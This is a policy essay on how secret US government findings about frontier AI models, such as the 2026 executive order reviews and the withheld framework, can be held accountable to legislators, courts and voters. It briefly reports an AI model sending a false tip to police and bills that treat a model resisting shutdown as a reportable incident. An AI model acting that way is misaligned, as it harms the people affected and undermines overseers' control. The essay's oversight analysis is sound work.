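The executive order of 2 June created a standing system for findings about AI models, and its full text is public in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that would measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations and would set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold and so counts as a *covered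 frontier model*.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

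Under the order, the 30 days end with release to trusted partners, and public release may come later. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The public may never learn about a finding. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or reveal that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA director could therefore designate a model before its release without anyone outside the review knowing, since customers would not see a product disappear.

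Nothing in the order's section on reviews authorises a mandatory licence for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the administration's later actions contradict this promise. Legally, the promise does not remove the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

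The argument that companies now needed the government's approval in practice is stronger. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in July. *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, drew the same conclusion from the two cases. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request.

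### The withheld framework

The White House said on Monday 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. The next day, officials told a group of technology companies that they would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so in the terms used earlier, the threshold is classified and the framework is only confidential. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

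Much of the framework leaked that same day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either phrase. It excluded open models, which developers release for others to download and run. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part.

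A month later, another Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), said that the participating companies had commented on a draft but were relying largely on memory of the final document, because the White House did not let them photograph or scan it. They still had questions about how to contact the government, who would review their models and which models were covered. One source summarised the definition of a covered frontier model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

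The White House did not invite some smaller developers to the August meeting. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that these companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that US allies were also unsure of their place in the system, because nobody had explained whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

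Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The administration had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered. The leaks had described the framework but had not included its text.

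### The case for publishing thresholds

The most practical criticism comes from *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), which calls security reviews before release reasonable in principle and proposes that the government publish its thresholds but keep its tests classified. Export rules for encryption have worked this way for decades. They gave the key length, in bits, at which controls applied, so a company could check its own product, while the government's methods for assessing the technology stayed secret.

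De Mooy's test is whether a developer can predict, before it finishes training a model, that the model will need a review. If it can, it has time to plan the launch and prepare secure access for officials. Otherwise, it may learn shortly before release that it has to wait.

It is hard to find an equivalent of key length for AI. Several laws and bills use the amount of computation in training, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can measure this in advance, but De Mooy admits it is a poor guide to danger. More efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and later fine-tuning can add new abilities. She therefore suggests a public screen based on computation or broad capabilities, followed by classified tests.

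A capability screen would resemble the criterion in the water example, "any AI model that can disable essential services without human help". Publishing such a general description would barely help an attacker. Publishing an exact passing score would be riskier, because a developer could adjust a model to finish just below it. That is a good reason to classify the score, but not the description.

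### The case for withholding the framework

The best-known defence is only partial. A Semafor columnist argued that the reviews give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help with cyberattack and cyberdefence. A state would want to keep that advantage private. If the NSA learned from a new model how to enter a rival's networks, publishing the result could lead the rival to fix the vulnerability.

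This is a strong argument for keeping test results and methods secret, and the order already keeps them secret for the benchmarking process. The argument is much weaker for keeping the framework secret, because the leaked parts concern access logs, storage and which companies take part, and none of them would reveal a method of attack.

The same columnist argued that AI evaluation is too immature for the government to have much to conceal, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody can certify a model as safe, so a published standard might create false confidence. An early standard could also be hard to change once companies had built their products around it. But if the framework contains so little, the government could publish it without revealing much. The columnist conceded that a secret process does not inspire confidence.

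The NSA and its partner agencies have published a usable definition in a related area that is just as new, even though the science is immature. The administration's October guidance on incidents defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls. The definition excludes incidents caused mainly by an outside attacker tricking the agent, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

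### Speed

The Anthropic order took effect within hours. A public notice would have been just as fast, because it would have had the same legal effect and needed no more consultation.

Secrecy had a purpose on the afternoon of 12 June, because a public warning at 1 pm would have given attackers a reason to look for the jailbreak while Fable 5 was still online. After the shutdown, there was reason to keep only the technique secret, since it might have worked on other models. That evening, the department could have confirmed the order and described the type of risk.

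Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it. Even organisations that defend critical infrastructure had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again. A few hours' notice might have let Anthropic identify such customers, but would not have been enough time to check every user's nationality. An emergency plan would need a list of essential users, prepared in advance, so that officials could exempt them from the start.

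The executive order has been slower. The agencies took two months to finish the framework, and GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in limited release while the government and OpenAI worked towards a broader launch. OpenAI said these reviews were not sustainable. Neither delay shows how the system would perform in an emergency, when a 30-day review could be far too long.

### Leakage

The administration failed to keep either the letter or the framework private for a week. The recipient disclosed the letter, and people at the August meetings described the framework to reporters. In both cases, the information had reached companies with their own reasons to talk. None of the reports on the framework disclosed the classified threshold. This is some evidence that classification protects information better than a request for discretion, but the threshold is also a technical score, which is less interesting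 to journalists and probably known to fewer people.

The leaks also left people poorly informed. Companies that had to follow the framework could not keep a copy and relied on memory, while outsiders read summaries of what those companies remembered. A government that expects a leak has a reason to publish an accurate version first, even if it would rather say nothing.

### Trust

People involved in the review seem to trust it more than outsiders do. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News. That was more positive than OpenAI's assessment in June, though the company depends on officials' goodwill and so has a reason to praise the review.

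Outsiders worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Without criteria, it would be hard to tell whether the selection was corrupt.

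Evidence about how secrecy affected the wider public is weak. A CBS News poll found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate use of AI. The poll did not measure the effect of secrecy, and people may have held that view for other reasons.

### Correcting mistakes

In the Anthropic case, private talks led the department to reverse its order within 18 days. This shows officials can change course without public pressure, although they were also facing a lawsuit and much criticism. The correction, if it was one, helped only Anthropic and its customers. Other developers did not learn what the department had got wrong or what Anthropic had fixed.

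Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release for thousands of hours in total, working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Researchers at another company found the jailbreak that prompted the order. If the flaw was serious, a wider group of testers had found something that a confidential review missed. But the flaw may have been minor, in which case officials acted on a warning that other experts could have challenged.

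The review under Executive Order 14409 offers fewer opportunities for such a challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Other public evidence has also become scarcer, because the government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

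The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already do defence work in secure facilities, so they could examine classified tests without making them public. An extra assessment could cause a serious delay in an emergency, but the centres could check the benchmark in advance. They would be well placed to find technical mistakes but not to notice political favouritism in the choice of trusted partners, so the Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for that choice.

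## Keeping a secret determination answerable to legislators, courts and voters

In an emergency, officials act faster than a legislature can vote, and courts tend to defer to them. The reasons officials give are often all that anyone else can judge, so critics of secret emergency powers argue that those reasons must be public. Immanuel Kant proposed a general test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. A minister who banned an AI model to protect a friend's company would fail this test, because the ban would not last once people knew the reason for it.

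The usual reply is that some honest policies also fail if the government discloses them. In the water example, the minister may want a few days for utilities to repair their control software before attackers learn that it is vulnerable. Voters would probably approve of the delay, but the minister cannot ask them without revealing the vulnerability.

### Theories of democratic secrecy

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a government may keep a policy secret if citizens and their representatives can openly judge the decision to keep it secret. For example, Parliament could debate in advance whether ministers may hide software flaws until repairs are ready, and who must know in the meantime, without hearing about any particular flaw. Similarly, people know that the police use unmarked cars and can object to the practice, but don't know where the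 cars are. The weakness of this approach is that publicly approving a type of secret doesn't show whether a minister later uses that permission honestly in a particular case.

Thompson's test also requires people to know that a secret exists. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen calls a secret *deep* if outsiders have no idea that officials are withholding anything, and *shallow* if they know there is a secret but not what it contains. How deep a secret is depends on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 is a shallow secret because the published order mentions it, so a senator can demand to see it. If the NSA director designated an unreleased model under that order, the designation could be a deep secret, and senators would not know to ask about it. This is a reason to publish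 the existence of a determination even when officials withhold everything else.

Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, doubts that legislators and judges can keep official secrecy in check. He argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that judges lack the knowledge to overrule officials about the harm a disclosure would cause. Legislative committees can obtain secrets, but they also deliberate in secret, so voters cannot tell whether a quiet committee is satisfied, ignorant or complicit. Sagar concludes that unauthorised leaks are often the most effective check, although leakers are unelected and may have their own motives. He would excuse a leaker who has clear evidence of wrongdoing, discloses no more than necessary and is willing to be identified. The anonymous sources who described the withheld AI framework to reporters would not meet all these conditions.

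In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposes that officials facing an extreme danger may break the law if they openly admit it afterwards and let the public decide what happens to them. A legislature could pass a law protecting them, or a jury could acquit them. If the public rejects what they did, they might be prosecuted or lose office. Gross wants this uncertainty to make officials hesitate.

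His model cannot justify a finding that stays secret, since the public cannot ratify what it has not heard of. Ratification may also come too late to give voters a real choice. If the government has already destroyed an AI model or bankrupted its developer, voters can only punish those responsible. The Cato Institute recommends a more cautious version for state governors, who would have to stay within the law. An emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require another vote and new evidence.

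### Written findings and notice to congressional leaders

US covert action law has the most detailed rules for secret presidential decisions. A covert action is an operation meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding first, staff must record the decision immediately and complete the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise an operation that has already taken place.

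The president normally informs the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may inform only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members receive a general description, and the president has to justify the restriction again if it lasts beyond 180 days.

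Requiring a written finding makes it hard for a president to deny responsibility and exposes operations that nobody with authority approved. Congress tightened the rules in 1991 because of the Iran–Contra affair. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, testified that he had destroyed a finding Reagan signed in December 1985 to approve an arms shipment that had already happened. In a second finding, in January 1986, Reagan told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the arms sales that November, when a Lebanese magazine reported them.

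Even when officials give notice properly, the recipients may also be unable to use it. In July 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. The rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy, and published the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the surveillance.

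The covert-action rules would not apply to an order telling an American developer to withdraw a model at home, but a law on AI determinations could borrow their requirements for a written finding, a 48-hour limit and notice to legislators from both parties. To avoid Rockefeller's problem, the law would also have to let each legislator bring an adviser with a security clearance and the skill to read a test report.

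### Judges who hear only one side

A judge can read classified evidence in private, without the other party or its lawyers present. The judge can then compare the order with the law and catch an order that exceeds the statute or a step that officials skipped. This private review is less reliable on disputed facts, because nobody in the room has a reason to contradict the government.

Sometimes the judge does not read the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who had died in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said disclosure would harm national security because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy online in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little or nothing about the secret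 equipment.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for US intelligence agencies, normally hears only from the government. It rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The rejections understate the court's scrutiny, because applicants often changed a request after the judges or their staff objected. The presiding judge counted substantive changes to 24 per cent of applications over three months in 2013.

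Britain appoints *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance, to see secret evidence and argue for the party excluded from seeing it. Once they have read the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, an advocate would need to ask the developer's engineers whether a jailbreak was serious, but these rules would restrict that conversation. A court has less reason to exclude a developer than a terrorism suspect, however, because the developer already has the model and may have found the flaw itself.

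### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside a government department, investigates illegality and waste there, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors can read files and question staff long after a decision, so they are well placed to discover that officials exceeded their orders. In 2004, the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used unauthorised techniques on detainees. The government did not publish most of the report until 2009.

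An inspector can also tell Congress that a secret exists without revealing it. In September 2019, Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told the House Intelligence Committee that he had received an urgent whistleblower complaint, which the acting director of national intelligence had not passed on. Atkinson did not describe its contents, but he turned what Pozen calls a deep secret into a shallow one, because the committee now knew the complaint existed and could demand it. Within weeks the committee had the complaint, which concerned President Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

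Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 he removed about 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. An inspector whom the president can remove with little consequence is a weak check on a finding that the president cares about.

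De Mooy would give inspectors a specific part in AI reviews. If the reviewing agency failed to publish a required report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would make its powers expire unless legislators renewed them. A renewal deadline does guarantee a decision, but not one on the merits. In June 2026, Congress let a major foreign surveillance power lapse after Trump had tied its renewal to an unrelated bill on voter identification, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*

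### Unclassified summaries

Published summaries reach voters, unlike briefings, closed hearings and most inspectors' reports. De Mooy suggests that the government publish annual figures on how many AI models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and give prompt notice of any restriction and the reason for it. Readers could not use these figures to check an individual finding, but they could see whether officials had restricted one company's models far more often than its competitors'.

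The officials who write a summary choose what to leave out. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and released a public paper on the same subject. The public paper dropped many of the estimate's qualifications, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

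A summary of evidence about an AI system could easily go wrong in the same way. "The model can disable water systems" would alarm people much more than "the model disabled a simulated water system in three of 40 attempts, with its safeguards switched off", although both could describe the same test. An opposition legislator who has read the full report could be asked to confirm that the summary is fair, which would not reveal any more of the evidence.

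### The telephone-records programme

Between 2006 and 2013, the US government collected the telephone records of most Americans under secret court orders. The programme is a useful test of secret oversight because the intelligence committees knew about it and judges repeatedly renewed it.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the government to obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006, the surveillance court approved an order requiring telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records showed the numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The court published nothing, and did not write an opinion explaining its reasoning until August 2013. *USA Today* had reported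 earlier in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting call records, so the public had heard of such a programme but not of the court's approval or the argument behind it.

The court did act on a serious violation, but only after the government reported it. In January 2009, officials admitted that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. The court had relied on the NSA's inaccurate description of its system for almost three years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency seek approval for most searches.

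Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The administration prepared classified explanations for members to read, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not send the rest of the House the letter offering them one. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, could warn the public only in general terms that the government had a secret interpretation of the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Wyden could not contradict him without disclosing classified information.

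That June, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The order named part of the telephone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the programme affected it, and it could therefore sue. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it affected them.

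In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges thought the government's reading of "relevant" had almost no limit. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved this reading by renewing the law, because many members may not have known about it and the public could not have known. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

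The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. It also created a panel of outside lawyers who can argue before the surveillance court when a case raises a new legal question. The director of national intelligence must now review each of the court's significant opinions and publish as much of it as practicable. If even a censored version would be too dangerous to release, the government must publish a summary of how the court interpreted the law.

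Defenders of the programme argued that terrorists would change how they communicated if they knew about it. That could justify hiding which numbers the NSA searched for, but it is a weaker reason to hide what Section 215 meant. Disclosure also appears to have done little harm. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. Clapper himself said that year that the government should have told the public about the programme soon after the September 2001 attacks.

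A duty like the one in the 2015 Act would have required the Commerce Department to publish at least a summary of the new interpretation of export law behind its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, even if every fact about the jailbreak stayed secret.

### Technical evidence from interested companies

Many legislators could understand the telephone programme once someone explained it. AI evidence is harder to understand, because its meaning depends on how the testers set up the model, how many attempts they allowed and whether the task resembled a real system. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now has a science and technology team, but the team could help legislators assess a secret finding only if its staff could see it.

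Much of the evidence will also come from the company whose model caused the problem. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay. An official who relied on the company would have known nothing about the tip for two months, even if the company had been honest.

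A company may also have reasons to leave things out. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps investigators. A company could instead exaggerate, for example to get the government to restrict a rival's model. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to alter. This evidence would let an outsider check a company's account, but the guidance is voluntary.

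AI evidence is often easier to check than most intelligence, because a technical expert with access to the model can run the test again, while a judge usually cannot question a foreign informant. Repeating the laboratory's test in the water example might take days, and would be a much better check than asking a committee to read the report. The Cato Institute suggests that an emergency declaration could depend on findings by a technical body independent of the company involved.

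*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) develops a similar idea for a US government project to build human-level AI. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. Specialist auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. Staff could raise concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve them, and a representative would speak for dissenters so that they stayed anonymous.

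The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and no government has tried it. The board would have more power than the Gang of Eight, whose members can object to an operation but cannot veto it. The board would not solve Sagar's problem, because voters still could not see whether it was doing its job. But Congress would have to debate the board's powers and membership in public before any secret decision reached the board, as Thompson recommends.

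### Bills to notify Congress of AI incidents

Several bills introduced in 2026 would give Congress or federal agencies earlier notice of dangerous AI incidents. None had become law by the start of December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require developers of designated models to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days. These include theft of a model's weights, a model's attempts to resist shutdown, and the discovery that a model could attack critical infrastructure. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have to inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours.

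Those ten are the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The bill leaves out the committees' senior minority members, so a president whose party controlled both chambers could comply fully while telling only two members of the opposition. The Gang of Eight, by contrast, is evenly split between the parties.

The bill has other gaps as a check on secret determinations:

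- It covers reports from companies. If the NSA found a danger through its own tests, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress.
- The department must "inform" the ten members of a report, but the bill does not say that they may read it or see the evidence.
- Read literally, the 30-day deadline for less urgent cases applies only to supplementary reports, so an initial report with no imminent risk might never reach Congress.
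- The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. In most cases, neither courts nor regulators could use them against the developer, which might encourage frankness but would also leave the public dependent on what officials chose to release.

A week is also a long time in an emergency. The bill requires the department to set a faster deadline for imminent risks but does not specify one. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence dating from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

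Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By late August it had gained two Democratic cosponsors but had not received a vote, according to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a legislation tracker page.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closer to addressing determinations. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress would receive every such order and a twice-yearly report on how the department had used the power, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. According to PRIA, a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final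 one up to 90 days, renewable.

Trahan's office describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order to Anthropic, because officials could have said they were acting on other grounds.

The Act would also require companies to report "critical safety incidents". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers, including loss of control over a model, require no actual harm. Officials could therefore hear about a failure before it hurt anyone.

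In November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

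A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse.

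Democrats will then control both chambers. Trump could veto the bills they pass, but their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and request export-control records without a new law. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate serious incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, according to Lau and colleagues. It would rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, but those contacts could decline to tell it anything.

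## Telling AI developers and infrastructure operators

Developers and operators, unlike legislators, have to carry out emergency measures. A developer can withdraw a model or fix its safeguards, and an operator can disconnect or repair the system the model threatens. Officials therefore often have to tell both before they tell the public, even if they intend to announce everything.

In the water example, the minister should write two different notices. The utilities need to know which control software is vulnerable, which connections to cut and when a repair will arrive. They can act on this without learning which AI model found the flaws. The developer needs answers to four questions:

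- Which model or technique is affected? Engineers have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it, so they need the version of the model, the instructions that the testers gave it and the result.
- What must stop? Customer access, internal use and further training are separate activities. A company that withdraws a product but keeps testing it may leave the danger in place.
- For how long? If the order ends when the model passes a particular test, the developer can start work on that test immediately. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no end date.
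- Are competitors under the same order? A company that stops alone loses customers and has more reason to fight the order in court. If the technique also works on a rival's model, stopping one product does not remove the danger.

### Who can receive a private notice

An official can reach a developer by phone in minutes and share details that would be reckless to publish, such as the exact wording that defeats a safeguard. The developer can also ask questions and correct mistakes before the government commits itself.

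These advantages shrink if the details are classified. The US government gives full security clearances only to citizens, and the background checks often take months. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo, a former research centre at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. A classified briefing might therefore reach a company's lawyer and head of security but not the people who trained the model.

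Officials can sometimes grant temporary clearances. In 2013 the FBI gave bank executives one-day clearances and told them over a secure video link who was behind a series of attacks on their websites. A one-day clearance suited executives who needed to hear a conclusion, but it would be less useful to engineers who have to work with the evidence for weeks.

Keeping the notice confidential without classifying it is usually simpler. Intelligence agencies often write an unclassified version of a secret report for this purpose. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a message. Red restricts it to the people in the conversation, amber to their organisation and its clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear allows anyone to read it. A foreign engineer without a clearance can read a red message. However, the labels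 are only a convention, and a recipient who ignores one loses the sender's trust but does not necessarily break the law.

Private notice also gives recipients an advantage. A developer that knows a rival's model is about to go offline could approach the rival's customers, and an investor could sell the rival's shares. US law does not clearly prohibit all trading on government secrets. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a case about leaks from a health agency to a hedge fund, a federal appeals court held that the agency's unpublished payment plans were not "property" under the fraud statutes prosecutors used. Officials can reduce the risk by having recipients first sign a confidentiality agreement, which can make later trading on the information illegal.

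### The April 2026 meeting with bank chiefs

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large US banks to the Treasury. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview that day and restricted its release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The officials wanted the banks to know about the danger from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*.

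The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were on the list. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank already had early access to the model. Most of the executives were in Washington for other meetings, according to Business Standard's *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). That made it easy to assemble them at short notice, when officials might otherwise have needed a secure call.

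The meeting stayed private for about two days. By 11 April, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was answering questions about it on Fox News, where he agreed that the matter was urgent. *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) also reported a similar meeting between Canada's central bank and the country's large banks.

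Anthropic had announced the model publicly, so the government was mainly keeping secret how worried it was. The secrecy protected no technical details, and it meant that thousands of smaller American banks weren't briefed. Many of these banks buy their main software from a few suppliers, so officials could have protected more banks by briefing the suppliers too.

The Federal Reserve itself had no access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after the meeting, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). During that time, other institutions began repairing their vulnerabilities. A regulator that cannot test a model can pass on a warning, but it will struggle to answer a bank's technical questions or judge whether the bank has done enough.

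The government has since planned a more permanent channel. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs to release first. Operators may hesitate to contribute. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by disclosing its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle, the administration's hub. If officials want operators to report flaws as well as receive warnings, they need to say in advance how regulators may use the reports.

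### Why two laboratories may both refuse to pause

Some measures only work if competitors act together. For example, each laboratory may be willing to pause only if it is sure the others will too. Privately notifying every laboratory can fail in this case, because none of them knows what the others know.

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A public announcement comes close to creating common knowledge, because each listener can see that the others heard it too. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that private messages do not.

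Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, sell similar models. The government has a one in ten chance of discovering a technique that lets criminals take over both. If it does and both laboratories pause, each gains 1 point. A laboratory that pauses alone loses 2, because its customers leave and criminals simply use the other model. A laboratory that carries on gets 0. If there is no danger, a laboratory that pauses loses 2 whatever the other does. Once a laboratory knows of the danger, it should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will.

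The government tells only Alder about the danger. Alder's computer automatically emails Birch, Birch's computer confirms, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Birch has received nothing. Either there is no danger (a probability of 0.9), or there is a danger and the first email got lost (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). Safety is 900 times more likely, so Birch carries on.
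2. Alder has sent its email and received no confirmation. Either the email got lost (0.01) or Birch's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The email is slightly more likely to be the lost one, at 50.3 per cent, and in that case Birch carries on. Alder can be at most 49.7 per cent sure that Birch will pause, which is less than two-thirds, so Alder carries on too.
3. Birch has received the email and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than Alder's reply. That would leave Alder in the position of step 2, where it carries on, so Birch does the same.
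4. The same argument applies after every further message. An exchange lasts 100 messages on average, and neither laboratory ever pauses.

If the government announced the danger publicly, each laboratory would know that the other had heard, so both could pause. The announcement would not guarantee a pause, because both would still carry on if each expected the other to.

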